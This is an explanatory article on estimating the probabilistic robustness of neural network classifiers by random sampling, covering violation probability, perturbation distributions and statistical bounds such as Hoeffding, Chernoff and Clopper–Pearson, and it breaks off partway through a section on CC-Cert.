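# Statistical estimation of probabilistic robustness of neural network classifiers

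## Classifiers, adversarial examples and testing by sampling

Probabilistic robustness measures how reliably a neural network's label stays the same under small random changes to its input. To estimate it, a tester takes one input, such as a photograph, draws many slightly altered copies at random, runs the network on each, and counts how many get a different label from the original. From that count the tester computes an upper bound on the share of all possible copies that would change the label. The method only requires running the network, so it works on systems whose internals the tester cannot see and on networks too large to analyse by proof. Researchers developed it from 2018 onwards, mostly for image classifiers, as an alternative to asking whether any small change can alter the label.

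### Scores, labels and perturbations

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. An image classifier receives the picture as a row of numbers, one per pixel if the picture is grey. In the usual description, given by Carlini and Wagner (2016) in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, the network computes a raw score, or "logit", for each class. The softmax function then converts the scores into numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1, and the label is the class with the highest number. Softmax preserves the order of the scores, so we can ignore it here and take the class with the highest logit.

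A picture of two pixels is enough to follow the argument. Each pixel has a brightness between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and there are two classes, "bright" and "dark". The score for "bright" is the sum of the two pixels, and the score for "dark" is 2 minus that sum, so the label is "bright" whenever the pixels add up to more than 1. Take the picture (0.58, 0.60). Its scores are 1.18 and 0.82, and its label is "bright". (Softmax turns the scores into 0.59 and 0.41. People often read such numbers as the network's certainty about a single picture. They are not the probability that this subject is about.)

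A perturbation is a change added to the input, pixel by pixel, and a norm measures its size. Most of the literature uses one of two norms. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel. Darkening both pixels of the example by 0.1 is a perturbation of size 0.1 in the ℓ∞ norm and about 0.14 in the ℓ2 norm. The difference grows with the number of pixels changed, so the same darkening applied to 784 pixels still has size 0.1 in the ℓ∞ norm but 2.8 in the ℓ2 norm.

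An ℓ2 change of size 1.0 can alter one pixel by 255 steps (the full range from black to white in an ordinary image file) or a thousand pixels by 8 steps each (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019, *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*). Researchers use both norms because they are simple, although neither matches human vision very well. Carlini and Wagner decline to say which is best.

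An adversarial example is an input within an allowed distance, the radius ε, of some original input, on which the prediction becomes wrong. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi, 2022) defines x′ as an adversarial example for x when d(x, x′) ≤ ε and f(x) ≠ f(x′), where d is the distance and f is the classifier. With an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1, the two-pixel picture has an adversarial example at (0.48, 0.50), where the pixels add up to 0.98 and the label is "dark".

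The formula refers to a changed label, while the definition refers to a wrong one. The two are equivalent if the network labels the original image correctly and the perturbation is too small to change what the image shows. They differ if the network mislabels the original, and Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, warn that a guarantee of stability around such an input guarantees only that the network stays wrong. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, compare each perturbed prediction with the network's original prediction, while Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, a benchmark of 229 trained models, compare it with the true label.

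### Whether, and how often

Most research on robustness concerns the worst case. In *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, Zhao (2025) distinguishes three worst-case questions: whether an adversarial example exists within the radius, how large the radius can grow before one appears, and which perturbation within the radius does the most damage. All three have exact answers for the two-pixel picture. An adversarial example exists within a radius of 0.1. None exists below a radius of 0.09, because the two pixels must lose a total of 0.18 before the label can change. The most damaging perturbation darkens both pixels by the full 0.1.

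The probabilistic question is how often a random perturbation changes the label. The answer depends on how the perturbations are distributed. Suppose each of the two pixels changes by an independent amount, with every value between −0.1 and +0.1 equally likely. The possible pictures fill a square with sides of 0.2. The label changes only where the two changes add up to less than −0.18, which is a triangle at one corner of the square. The triangle has an area of 0.0002 and the square an area of 0.04, so the label changes for 0.5% of perturbations, or one in 200. This number is the violation probability, p. Zhao interprets it as a long-run frequency, meaning the share of draws that change the label in an endless series of independent draws.

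So the same picture fails the worst-case test but passes 199 out of 200 random tests. In real networks the gap is usually far wider. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), the paper that gave adversarial examples their name, compares the two kinds of distortion directly. The researchers trained a small network on MNIST, a standard collection of 784-pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits, and it mislabelled 2% of test digits. They then searched for the smallest distortion that would change each digit's label. They found one for every test digit, with an average size of about 0.06 per pixel. Random noise of about the same size raised the error rate only from 2% to 2.2%. They described adversarial examples as lying in low-probability "pockets" that are hard to find by randomly sampling around an input.

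Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed that adversarial examples arise because many small changes add up. In a 784-pixel version of the two-pixel classifier, the score for "bright" is still the sum of all the pixels. An attacker who darkens every pixel by 0.1 lowers the sum by 78.4. Random changes of up to 0.1 in either direction mostly cancel, and typically move the sum by about 1.6. If a picture's sum is 20 above the boundary, the attack easily changes its label, but the random changes practically never do. Real networks are not simple sums, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave enough like sums locally to be vulnerable in the same way. Their best-known demonstration altered a photograph of a panda by 0.007 per pixel, about the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record, and a large image classifier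 labelled the result a gibbon.

### Tests as coin tosses

Geometry gave the value of p for two pixels, but nobody can do the same calculation for a real network, because nobody can write down the shape of the region where the label changes. A tester can instead draw a perturbation, run the network, and record 1 if the label changes and 0 if it does not. Baluta, Chua and colleagues (2020) base their method on such tests in *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks*. Each test is like tossing a coin that lands heads with unknown probability p, and the natural estimate of p is the number of heads divided by the number of tosses.

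The comparison is exact if the tosses are independent. This requires independent draws and a network that carries nothing over from one run to the next, which holds for ordinary classifiers. No other property of the network affects the comparison. The number of tosses needed for a given precision depends on p, not on the number of pixels in the picture or layers in the network, although each toss takes more computation with a larger network. This is why sampling can handle networks that other methods cannot.

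For the two-pixel picture, a thousand draws yield five label changes on average, though one run may give three and the next eight. With only a hundred draws, the chance of seeing no label change is 0.995^100, or about 61%. A run of a hundred draws with no label changes is therefore weak evidence, because it is the most likely result for this picture as well as the certain result when p is zero.

The violation probability p is easy to confuse with the confidence of a test, which the literature writes as 1 − δ. The network, the picture and the distribution of perturbations determine p, so its value is fixed before anyone runs a test. The confidence describes the testing procedure, and δ is the largest probability, over the random samples, that the procedure returns a wrong verdict.

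Suppose that a user will accept a p of at most 1%. A tester draws 299 perturbations and declares "p is at most 1%" only if none of them changes the label; otherwise the tester declares nothing. If p were above 1%, the chance of 299 clean draws would be below 0.99 to the power 299, which is just under 5%, so the procedure has a confidence of 95%. A tester who wants 99% needs 459 clean draws. The higher confidence doesn't make the picture more robust, since its p is still 0.5%. That p is within the user's limit, but the picture passes the 299-draw test only 22% of the time and the 459-draw test only 10% of the time. Much of the later work on these methods tries to certify more of the inputs that meet the limit. A confidence of 95% also doesn't mean that this picture has a 95% chance of having a p below 1%, because its p is fixed and only the sample varies from run to run.

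Baluta and colleagues distinguish the probability that a perturbation changes the label from the probability that the test gives a wrong answer. In experiments with their tool, PROVERO, they tested whether fewer than one perturbation in a thousand changes the label, and allowed a 1% chance of a wrong answer. Others use the terms more loosely. Weng, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *PROVEN*, report improvements over worst-case methods "with at least a 99.99% confidence", but the 99.99% is a lower bound on the share of perturbations that leave the prediction unchanged. PROVEN computes this bound from the network's weights without drawing samples, so there is no sampling error for a confidence level to describe. In the terms used here, the result means that p is at most 0.01%. Readers can't rely on the symbols either, since Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, write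 δ for the radius and ε for the tolerated probability.

### Where the idea came from

Researchers had studied the effect of random noise on classifiers before 2018, but Weng and colleagues objected that the existing bounds relied on assumptions about the network that nobody could check. Then, within about fifteen months, four groups proposed verifying the probability itself. Webb and colleagues were first, in November 2018, with a sampling method designed for very small values of p. PROVEN followed a month later. In February 2019, Mangal and colleagues introduced "probabilistic robustness" as a new property for settings without an attacker. They defined it over random pairs of nearby inputs instead of perturbations of one given input, and had not yet tested their algorithm for checking it.

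PROVERO, which appeared in February 2020, gives its verdicts with a formal high-probability guarantee (a δ). Webb's method seemed to lack such a guarantee, so Cohen and colleagues had chosen not to use it in their own work.

The groups gave much the same two reasons for changing the question. The first was that worst-case proofs did not scale. Finding the exact distance to the nearest adversarial example is NP-complete for common networks, meaning roughly that no known method solves every case quickly. Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2019 that exact methods had not been shown to work on networks with more than about 100,000 activations (the outputs of individual units). By comparison, Baluta and colleagues ran PROVERO on 38 networks, the five largest of which have 15 to 50 million units each. Faster approximate proof methods existed, but they often gave no answer.

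The other reason was that a yes-or-no answer doesn't measure how robust a failing network is. At radius 0.1, 0.5% of perturbations change the label of the picture (0.58, 0.60) and 45% change the label of (0.50, 0.51), but the worst-case verdict for both is "not robust". Webb and colleagues gave the example of a network that classifies objects in the path of a self-driving car. Nobody is likely to train one that is perfectly robust, so the verdict would nearly always be "no", and the manufacturer would still have to decide whether the car is safe enough to sell. They argued that most applications have some acceptable level of risk, and that the manufacturer needs to know whether the network's risk is below that level.

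The complaint about scale may cease to apply as proof tools improve, though Brau and colleagues, writing in October 2026, still rule out exact proofs for real-time use on networks of any interesting size. The complaint about yes-or-no answers would apply even to a perfect proof tool, but it matters only where the perturbations arise by chance. Webb and colleagues conceded that against an effective adversary, the distance to the closest counterexample may matter more than how common counterexamples are. An attacker who knows the two-pixel classifier doesn't need to draw perturbations at random, because darkening both pixels by 0.1 works every time.

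## The violation probability and what it depends on

Webb and colleagues define the violation probability p in terms of a network, a function that marks violations, and a probability distribution over inputs. Changing any of these changes p, sometimes by a factor of fifty for the same image. Because p depends on the perturbation distribution as much as on the network, a tester has to take that distribution into account, though an attacker can ignore it.

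### The definition

The function that marks violations is called the property function, s(x). For a classifier, let z_i(x) be the score of class i at the input x, and let c be the label that the network gives the original image. Then

s(x) = the largest value of z_i(x) − z_c(x) over all classes i other than c.

The quantity s(x) is the score of the strongest rival class minus the score of the original class. It is zero or positive exactly when the label changes (a tie counts as a change), and negative otherwise. The two-pixel classifier has only one rival class, so s(x) is 2 minus twice the sum of the pixels. It equals −0.36 for the original picture (0.58, 0.60) and +0.04 for the darkened picture (0.48, 0.50).

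The distribution enters as a density q(x), which describes how likely each perturbed image is. The violation probability is the total probability of the region where s is not negative:

p = ∫ 1[s(x) ≥ 0] q(x) dx

Here 1[…] is 1 where the condition holds and 0 elsewhere. With independent uniform noise of up to 0.1 per pixel, q is 25 everywhere in the square of possible pictures (1 divided by the square's area). Integrating q over the triangle where the label changes gives 0.5% again.

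The same integral applies to other properties. Webb and colleagues also describe a network that steers an unmanned aircraft, where s(x) ≥ 0 means that a steering decision breaks a collision-avoidance rule.

### Which label counts as right

Suppose the picture (0.58, 0.60) really shows something dark, so the network misclassifies it even without noise. The violation probability p is still 0.5% when measured against the network's own label, but it is 99.5% when measured against the true label, because the network is right only in the rare cases where noise flips its answer.

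Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted the definitions in use into three types. "Prediction change" compares the network's label for the perturbed image with its label for the original image. "Corrupted instance" compares the network's label for the perturbed image with the true label of the original image, and "error region" compares it with the true label of the perturbed image.

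Error region is arguably closest to what people mean by a mistake, but Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019) point out in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* that testers usually can't measure it, because nobody has labelled the perturbed images. They also reject prediction change for judging a whole network. A network that gives every image the same label never changes its prediction, so its p is 0 everywhere. For a single image, prediction change has the practical advantage of not requiring the true label.

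### Norm, radius and shape

For the two-pixel picture under uniform noise, p is (1 − 0.09/ε)²/2 once the radius ε reaches 0.09. This gives 0 at a radius of 0.09, 0.5% at 0.1 and 15% at 0.2. p also depends on the norm. In the ℓ2 norm, a radius of 0.1 gives a disc that does not reach the boundary, so p is 0. The smallest disc that encloses the square of radius 0.1 has a radius of 0.14, which gives a p of 1.9%.

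Real networks show the same dependence on radius. In *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested ResNet-18, a common image network, on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. On photographs the network labelled correctly without noise, uniform noise caused errors in about 0.3% of draws at an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255, 0.7% at 8/255 and 2.7% at 16/255.

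A larger radius doesn't always increase p, though. If a network errs only in one small region near the original picture, doubling the radius in two dimensions spreads the noise over four times the area and cuts p to a quarter. But enlarging the radius can't remove an adversarial example that already lies within it.

Even a fixed norm and radius leave the shape of the noise open. Keep the ℓ∞ radius at 0.1 and consider three kinds of noise:

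- If each pixel changes independently and uniformly, p is 0.5%.
- If the lighting changes, so that both pixels move by the same uniform amount, the label flips whenever that amount is below −0.09, and p is 5%.
- If each pixel jumps by exactly 0.1, up or down with equal chance, both go down a quarter of the time, and p is 25%.

The effect is large in trained networks too. Zhang and colleagues report that in PRBench, a standard ResNet-18 at radius 0.12 kept 47% of its correct labels under uniform noise and about 31% under Gaussian noise. To specify Gaussian noise fully, the tester must choose its spread and, because a Gaussian has no natural limit, decide what to do with draws outside the radius.

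The tester must also decide what to do with draws that fall outside the valid pixel range. Take the picture (1.00, 0.15), whose first pixel is already fully white. Half of all uniform draws would push that pixel above 1. If the tester sets those values back to 1, p is 3.1%. Redrawing them instead doubles p to 6.25%, because every accepted draw then darkens the pixel. The choice matters for handwritten digits, where most of the background is pure black and so also lies at the edge of the range. Webb and colleagues note that an ℓ∞ ball of radius 1 covers the entire space of images. A uniform draw from that space is static unrelated to the original picture.

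### Why nearly every draw has full length

With hundreds of pixels, almost every perturbation drawn uniformly within a radius is about as large as the radius allows, whereas in two dimensions the draws are a mixture of small and large perturbations.

Almost all uniform draws from a high-dimensional ball land near its surface, because the volume of a ball in d dimensions grows with the d-th power of its radius. The share of the ball within 99% of the full radius is 0.99^d, which is 98% for two pixels but 0.04% for the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit. The same holds for the ℓ∞ norm, where a perturbation is small only if every pixel changes little. In effect, the violation probability p describes perturbations in random directions at nearly full length, and a tester who cares about smaller ones has to draw from a smaller ball.

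As in the 784-pixel classifier, random changes mostly cancel. In the ℓ2 norm, a random perturbation of that many pixels typically moves the input towards or away from a given flat boundary by about 1/28 (1/√784) of the perturbation's length. If the boundary is only a tenth of the radius away, about 0.25% of random draws cross it.

*Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) examines how much ordinary accuracy a linear classifier must give up to be robust, using two classes of normally distributed inputs and uniform ℓ2 noise. If the classifier must resist every perturbation, the accuracy loss stays substantial however many dimensions there are. If it may fail on a fixed share of perturbations, however small, the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions. With 784 dimensions and a tolerance of 1%, an input needs to be only about 8%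 of the perturbation radius away from the boundary. Probabilistic robustness is therefore easy to achieve in high dimensions, but for the same reason it is a much weaker property than adversarial robustness.

### From one image to a test set

So far, p has described a single image. To compare two networks, researchers summarize p over many images in one of two ways. The first is the average of p over the test set. The second, which Robey and colleagues introduced as ProbAcc, is the share of images whose p is at most some limit ρ. This limit plays the role of the threshold θ.

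The two can rank models in opposite orders. Here are two models tested on three images, with a limit of 1%:

| | p, image 1 | p, image 2 | p, image 3 | Average p | Share with p ≤ 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0% | 0% | 30% | 10% | 2 of 3 |
| Model B | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 0 of 3 |

Model B makes a fifth as many errors under noise, but model A meets the limit on two images and model B on none. Which model is better depends on what the user needs. Wang, Webb and Rainforth give the example of a network that diagnoses disease from medical scans, where the imaging equipment adds random noise. If noise often causes errors on a fifth of patients, there will be many misdiagnoses even if the network is perfectly robust on the rest, which is a reason to use the average violation probability. A hospital that wants to know which scans it can safely leave to the network would prefer the share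 of scans that meet the limit.

Robey and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10 appear to contain a reversal of this kind. They compared a network trained in the standard way with one trained on attacked images, under uniform noise with an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. The standard network had higher average accuracy under noise (91.3% against 84.2%) but lower ProbAcc at a limit of 1% (79.2% against 82.3%).

Unlike in the table, the network trained on attacked images has the lower average here because it makes more mistakes on clean images. These figures count every test image and use the true label, so an image that the network gets wrong without any noise usually counts as a failure of robustness. The standard network labelled 94.4% of the clean images correctly, and the network trained on attacked images only 84.4%. Dividing by those shares gives rough figures for the correctly labelled images alone.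 The average accuracies become 96.7% for the standard network and 99.7% for the other, and the ProbAcc figures become 84% and 98%, so the network trained on attacked images is ahead on both measures.

Using the network's own label as the reference distorts ProbAcc in the opposite direction. A misclassified image that keeps the same wrong label counts as a success, so a network that gives every image the same label gets a perfect ProbAcc. In PRBench, Zhang and colleagues exclude misclassified originals for this reason. But each network is then tested on a different set of images, and one that is right only on easy images may look very robust. ProbAcc is therefore hard to interpret unless clean accuracy is reported with it.

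### Distance and volume

A classifier can have a higher p than another even though its nearest adversarial example is further away, so p isn't a reliable substitute for that distance. Baluta and colleagues illustrate this with a drawing of two classifiers, in which the one with the more distant nearest error gets most of the surrounding points wrong and the other gets most of them right.

A hypothetical example with two classifiers on a disc around the input illustrates the disagreement. The "ring" classifier is correct up to 60% of the radius and wrong everywhere beyond. The inner disc holds 36% of the area, so p is 64%. The "wedge" classifier is wrong only in a slice 10 degrees wide, starting at 20% of the radius, so its p is 2.7%. An attacker limited to 40% of the radius can fool the wedge classifier but not the ring classifier, although the ring classifier has 24 times the violation probability.

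Baluta and colleagues used the picture to argue that p is also useful in security. Randomized smoothing is a defence that runs a network on many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common label. It returns the correct label with the wedge classifier and a wrong one with the ring classifier, so a designer choosing a network for this defence should choose the one with the smaller p, even if its nearest error is closer to the input.

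Adversarial examples can exist even when p is exactly zero, because they can lie on a set of measure zero, which random draws have no chance of hitting. Webb and colleagues at one point equate a p of zero with formal verification, but they concede this exception later in the paper. In the two-pixel picture, for example, when the ℓ∞ radius is exactly 0.09, the darkest corner of the square is (0.49, 0.51). The pixels there add up to exactly 1, so the label is "dark" and the point is an adversarial example. It is the only one in the square, and a single point has no area, so p is 0.

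Robey and colleagues make the same distinction in their definitions. The supremum of the loss is its worst case over all perturbations, while the essential supremum ignores sets of perturbations with probability zero and so can be smaller. Setting the tolerance to zero gives only the essential supremum.

This gap is narrower for ordinary networks, because their scores vary continuously with the input. If a rival class scores strictly higher at some point, it also scores higher in a small region around that point, and uniform noise gives that region positive probability. Violations can therefore have zero probability only if they are all exact ties, like the corner above. A more serious practical problem is that p can be positive but far too small to detect with any feasible number of draws.

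Thin sets matter more when the noise is restricted. If a tester varies only the brightness of an image, the possible results form a line through the space of images. Every adversarial example off that line has probability zero, even if it lies inside a large region of adversarial examples.

### Rotations, colours and words

Adding small independent amounts to pixels is a poor way to describe many image changes, such as a change in brightness. *PRoA* (Zhang, Ruan and Fieldsend, 2022) defines "functional perturbations", which include rotation, recolouring and blur. Each uses a function to transform the whole image, with a few parameters, such as the angle of a rotation, controlling the change. The tester draws the parameters at random, applies the function and checks the classifier's label. Additive noise is the special case in which the parameters are the pixel changes themselves.

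Suppose a network recognises a sign at every angle between −30 and +27 degrees but fails from 27 to 30. If all angles between −30 and +30 are equally likely, p is 3/60, or 5%. The rotated images may be far from the original in any pixel norm, even though a person sees the same sign. Because there is only one parameter, the draws don't concentrate near the limits, and half of them are rotations of less than 15 degrees in either direction.

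The definition also applies to inputs other than images, because Baluta and colleagues require only that the tester can sample from the input space. In *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, Levene and Harris (2026) adapted Gaussian noise to tables of medical data. They scaled the noise to the spread of each numerical column and rounded the result in columns of whole numbers. They left categories such as gender unchanged, since altering one would change what the record means.

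Text consists of discrete tokens (words or pieces of words), which a tester can replace at random with others of similar meaning. If each word in a ten-word film review has three acceptable substitutes, there are 4^10, or about a million, versions of the review. The integral becomes a sum, and if all versions are equally likely, p is the share of them that change the label. Every version has a nonzero probability, so a single adversarial wording adds about one in a million to p. It is hard to decide which substitutes are acceptable. A substitution that turns praise into criticism should change the label, and treating that change as a violation would count a correct response as an error.

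### Noise in real use

Zhang, Ruan and Fieldsend argue that their perturbations represent real use better than pixel noise does, because a camera on a self-driving car shakes on bumpy roads and produces rotated or blurred pictures. This argument is plausible about which kinds of change occur but less informative about how often each angle or degree of blur occurs, and p depends on those frequencies. It also requires that a person would still give the transformed image the same label, which they assume for all parameters within the chosen range.

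Matching them is harder than choosing a realistic type of noise. Wang, Zhang and colleagues note that sensor noise may increase in the darker parts of an image, and that motion blur depends on an object's speed. The noise distribution then differs from one input to the next. They regard the uniform and Gaussian distributions used in the literature as illustrations, and doubt that testers can usually gather enough evidence to justify a particular distribution.

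Wang, Webb and Rainforth argue that the distribution need not model real noise accurately, as long as it covers every perturbation the user worries about. They found that networks trained with strong noise generally performed well under weaker noise. This supports their advice for training but not for measuring p, which can be ten times too low if the real noise is shared between pixels, as in the lighting example.

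Wang, Zhang and colleagues propose replacing the single distribution with a set of plausible ones and reporting the worst p across the set. To search for it, they trained a flexible noise generator to cause as many errors as possible. On CIFAR-10 with a radius of 16/255, ResNet-18 kept 97.2% of its correct labels under uniform noise, 95.3% under Gaussian noise, 76.3% under the learned noise, and none under AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks.

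The 76.3% figure is above the true minimum. It comes from a generator that used both the image and its label, which in principle should do at least as much damage as a more restricted one. But a generator that used neither lowered the figure to 73.3%, and one that used only the label lowered it to 64.9%, so the search evidently did not find the worst distributions available to it.

The result also depends on which distributions are in the set. Wang, Zhang and colleagues prove that if the set contains every distribution within the radius, the result is adversarial robustness, because one of those distributions puts all its probability on an adversarial example, if one exists. To get a different result, the tester has to exclude some distributions as unrealistic, which takes the same kind of evidence about real noise that was already missing.

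## Bounds from a fixed number of samples

The estimate of p is k/n, where k of the n draws changed the label. If the draws are independent, k follows the binomial distribution. The estimate can fall below p by chance, so a statistical certificate adds an allowance large enough that the total falls below p in at most a fraction δ of runs. There are three standard ways to compute the allowance, and for small p their results can differ by a factor of more than thirty.

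### Hoeffding's inequality

Wassily Hoeffding's inequality, from 1963, limits how far an average of independent values between 0 and 1 can stray from its expected value. For the share of label changes, the one-sided form is

P(p − k/n ≥ η) ≤ exp(−2nη²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for n gives

n = ln(1/δ) / (2η²)

With that many draws, the tester can state that p is at most k/n + η, with confidence 1 − δ. For δ = 0.01, an allowance of η = 0.01 takes 23,026 draws and an allowance of 0.001 takes about 2.3 million. (The two-sided form, which also guards against estimates that are too high, has 2/δ in place of 1/δ and needs 26,492 draws for η = 0.01.)

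Increasing precision takes many more samples than increasing confidence. Dividing η by ten multiplies n by a hundred, whereas lowering δ from 1% to one in a million only triples it. *Get Global Guarantees* (Mu and Lim, 2025) describes such certificates as confusing because they give the probability of a claim about another probability. No finite sample can eliminate the probability δ that the claim is wrong, but the tester can make it negligible with a modest increase in n, which partly answers this objection.

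Hoeffding's formula for n doesn't contain p, so n must be large enough for the value of p at which estimates vary most. The variance of a single 0-or-1 result is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is one half and about 0.001 when p is 0.001. With 23,026 draws and a p of 0.001, the estimate k/n typically misses p by about 0.0002. The allowed error of 0.01 is nearly fifty times that size and ten times p.

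### Bounds for small probabilities

The multiplicative Chernoff bound measures the error relative to p. For any γ between 0 and 1,

P(k/n ≤ (1 − γ)p) ≤ exp(−npγ²/2)

Suppose the user's limit θ is 0.001, and the tester accepts the image if k/n is at most half of that. If p is 0.001 or more, the Chernoff bound shows that the chance of acceptance is at most exp(−0.001n/8), which falls to 1% at 36,842 draws. With Hoeffding's inequality, the same guarantee takes 9.2 million draws. The required number of draws grows as 1/θ under the Chernoff bound and as 1/θ² under Hoeffding's.

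The Clopper–Pearson method, from 1934, uses the binomial distribution itself. Its upper limit U is the value of p at which a count of k or lower would have a probability of exactly δ:

Σ C(n, i) Uⁱ (1 − U)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = δ, summed over i from 0 to k

If p were above U, a count this low would be even less likely than δ. The equation has no simple solution for most values of k, but software solves it instantly. Here are the upper bounds on p that the three methods give after 10,000 draws, with δ = 0.01:

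| Label changes (k) | k/n | Hoeffding | Chernoff | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.52% | 0.09% | 0.05% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.62% | 0.25% | 0.20% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 2.02% | 0.77% | 0.69% |
| 5,000 | 50% | 51.5% | 52.2% | 51.2% |

The two-pixel picture has a p of 0.5%, so sampling it would typically give a result like the third row. A user who accepts a p of up to 1% would then get a certificate from Clopper–Pearson or Chernoff but not from Hoeffding. When p is near one half, Hoeffding's bound is slightly better than Chernoff's and nearly as good as Clopper–Pearson's, but a classifier that changes its label half the time is of little interest here.

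### Runs without a label change

If no draw changes the label, the Clopper–Pearson equation reduces to (1 − U)ⁿ = δ. A clean run therefore proves that p is at most θ once

n ≥ ln(δ) / ln(1 − θ), or roughly ln(1/δ)/θ

This rule gives the 299 and 459 draws used in the first section. For θ = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, it requires 4,603 draws. With the same 4,603 draws and no failures, Hoeffding's inequality would prove only that p is at most 2.2%.

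A hundred clean draws were weak evidence of robustness for the two-pixel picture. In *ProCerDCL*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give a similar warning about compilers that optimise networks for particular hardware. If the compiled network's labels differ from the original's on 1% of inputs, there is a 37% chance that 100 draws will show no difference. At 99% confidence, 100 draws with no difference show only that p, the rate at which the labels differ, is at most 4.5%.

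Without further assumptions, no method can prove more from a clean run. Two networks could be identical except in a region with a probability just above 0.001, where only the second network changes its label. Any run that misses the region gives the same results for both. With fewer than 4,603 draws, more than 1% of runs miss it, so a rule that certifies the first network from so few draws will wrongly certify the second more than 1% of the time.

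Under the zero-violation rule, a single label change is enough for the run to fail to establish the bound. A tester can allow for a few changes by drawing more samples. Proving that p is at most 0.001 takes about 6,640 draws if the tester allows one change, 8,400 if two and 20,100 if ten. The tester has to choose the number of allowed changes in advance, because drawing 4,603 times and continuing to 6,640 only if one change turns up would raise the error probability from 1% to about 1.6%. Sequential tests correct for this kind of repeated checking.

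### What the guarantee requires

Like the comparison with coin tosses, all three bounds require independent draws and a network that carries nothing over from one run to the next. They also require a fixed n. Li and colleagues add that the network's output for an input must not depend on the other inputs in the same batch, which rules out networks that normalise each image using the rest of its batch.

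The tester reduces each draw to a 0 or a 1 before doing any statistics, so the distribution of the number of 1s depends only on n and p. Once these are fixed, the network's weights, size and architecture make no difference, and neither does the number of pixels, even though Mu and Lim count more than 10²⁰⁰ possible neighbours for an image of a handwritten digit. Similarly, an opinion poll needs no more respondents in a large country than in a small one.

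### Searching for the largest radius

Statistical robustness certificates (SRC), a method from 2021, use random perturbations and Hoeffding's inequality to search for the largest radius at which a classifier stays acceptably robust. Each radius has its own p and needs its own test, so a tester who tries ten radii and wants a total error of 1% should allow each test only 0.1%, which takes 1.5 times as many draws per radius. Because p can fall as the radius grows, the search finds only the largest tested radius that passed.

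Zhang and colleagues adapted SRC as a baseline for their own method, PRoA, which decides how many samples to draw as it runs. They used a tolerance of 5% and 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. When they randomly resized the images by up to 30%, SRC certified 49.7% of them for a normally trained ResNet-18 at δ = 10⁻⁴, and PRoA certified 67.1%. A grid search over sizes found no error for 45.4% of the images, so SRC gained little from the 5% tolerance. In another test, with changes to brightness and contrast and δ = 10⁻¹⁰, SRC reached no verdict on 82 of 500 images, and PRoA certified 69 of those. These figures may not show SRC at its best because they come from a competitor's adaptation, though Hoeffding's large allowance would produce the same pattern.

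### Certifying how far ahead the label is

A clean run contains more information than the absence of label changes, since some draws may have come close to changing the label. Anderson and Sojoudi, in *Data-Driven Certification of Neural Networks with Random Input Noise*, use this information. For each draw they compute the lead, meaning the original class's score minus a rival's. They then bound the lead that the network keeps with probability at least 1 − θ. In the simplest version of their method, the bound is the smallest lead in the sample, provided that

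n ≥ (2/θ)(ln(1/δ) + 1)

If the smallest lead is positive, the probability that the label changes to that rival is at most θ.

For θ = 0.001 and δ = 10⁻⁵ the formula gives 25,026 draws, but 11,508 are enough. The smallest lead overstates the true value only if every draw misses the worst 0.1% of perturbations, and the chance of this falls to 10⁻⁵ after 11,508 draws. The extra draws make it harder to get a certificate. An image with a p of 0.01%, a tenth of the allowed value, passes all 11,508 draws about 32% of the time but passes all 25,026 only 8% of the time.

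Anderson and Sojoudi compared their method with PROVEN, which computes its bound from the network's weights. They tested both on ten MNIST images with uniform ℓ∞ noise. For a network with three hidden layers of 1,024 units and a radius of 0.1, the smallest lead averaged 31, while PROVEN's bound averaged −729, and a negative bound certifies nothing. Sampling took 2.3 seconds per image on a laptop and still certified eight of the ten images at a radius of 0.5.

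Two details weaken the comparison. Each test considered only one randomly chosen rival class, so it didn't rule out a change to one of the other eight. Taking the smallest lead over all nine rivals would fix this without extra draws. Also, at a radius of 0.01, PROVEN's bound was higher, 69 against 37, although the smallest lead stayed near 37 whether the sample had 101 draws or 25,026. If PROVEN's bound is valid, the two methods were probably tested on different rivals or images, but that difference would hardly explain a gap as large as the one at radius 0.1.

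The method needs the same independence as the other bounds, so the tester cannot concentrate on perturbations that look dangerous. When several noise distributions are plausible, Anderson and Sojoudi propose testing each one separately, with δ divided by the number of distributions, and reporting the lowest bound.

They also compare their method with two others. Zakrzewski's 2004 method certifies runs with no violations, assuming that every value of p was equally likely beforehand. It needs exactly one draw fewer than the zero-violation rule. DeepPAC fits a linear function of the pixels to the network's scores, so its sample size grows with the number of fitted coefficients, and therefore with the number of pixels. For MNIST images at the settings above, it needs about 14 million draws.

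### CC-Cert and the missing tail

Pautov, Tursynbek and colleagues (2021), in *CC-Cert*, tried to certify far smaller probabilities, down to 10⁻¹⁰, from 6,000 draws per image. For each draw, they measured Z, the largest change in any class's softmax output. Let d be half the gap between the two highest outputs for the original image. The label can't change while Z is below d, because the leading class loses less than half the gap and every rival gains less than half. So p is at most P(Z ≥ d). For the two-pixel picture, d is 0.09 and P(Z ≥ d) is 0.57%, slightly above the true p of 0.5% because strong brightening also moves the outputs by more than d without changing the label.

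They then applied the Chernoff–Cramér bound, which holds for every positive t:

P(Z ≥ d) ≤ E[exp(tZ)] / exp(td)

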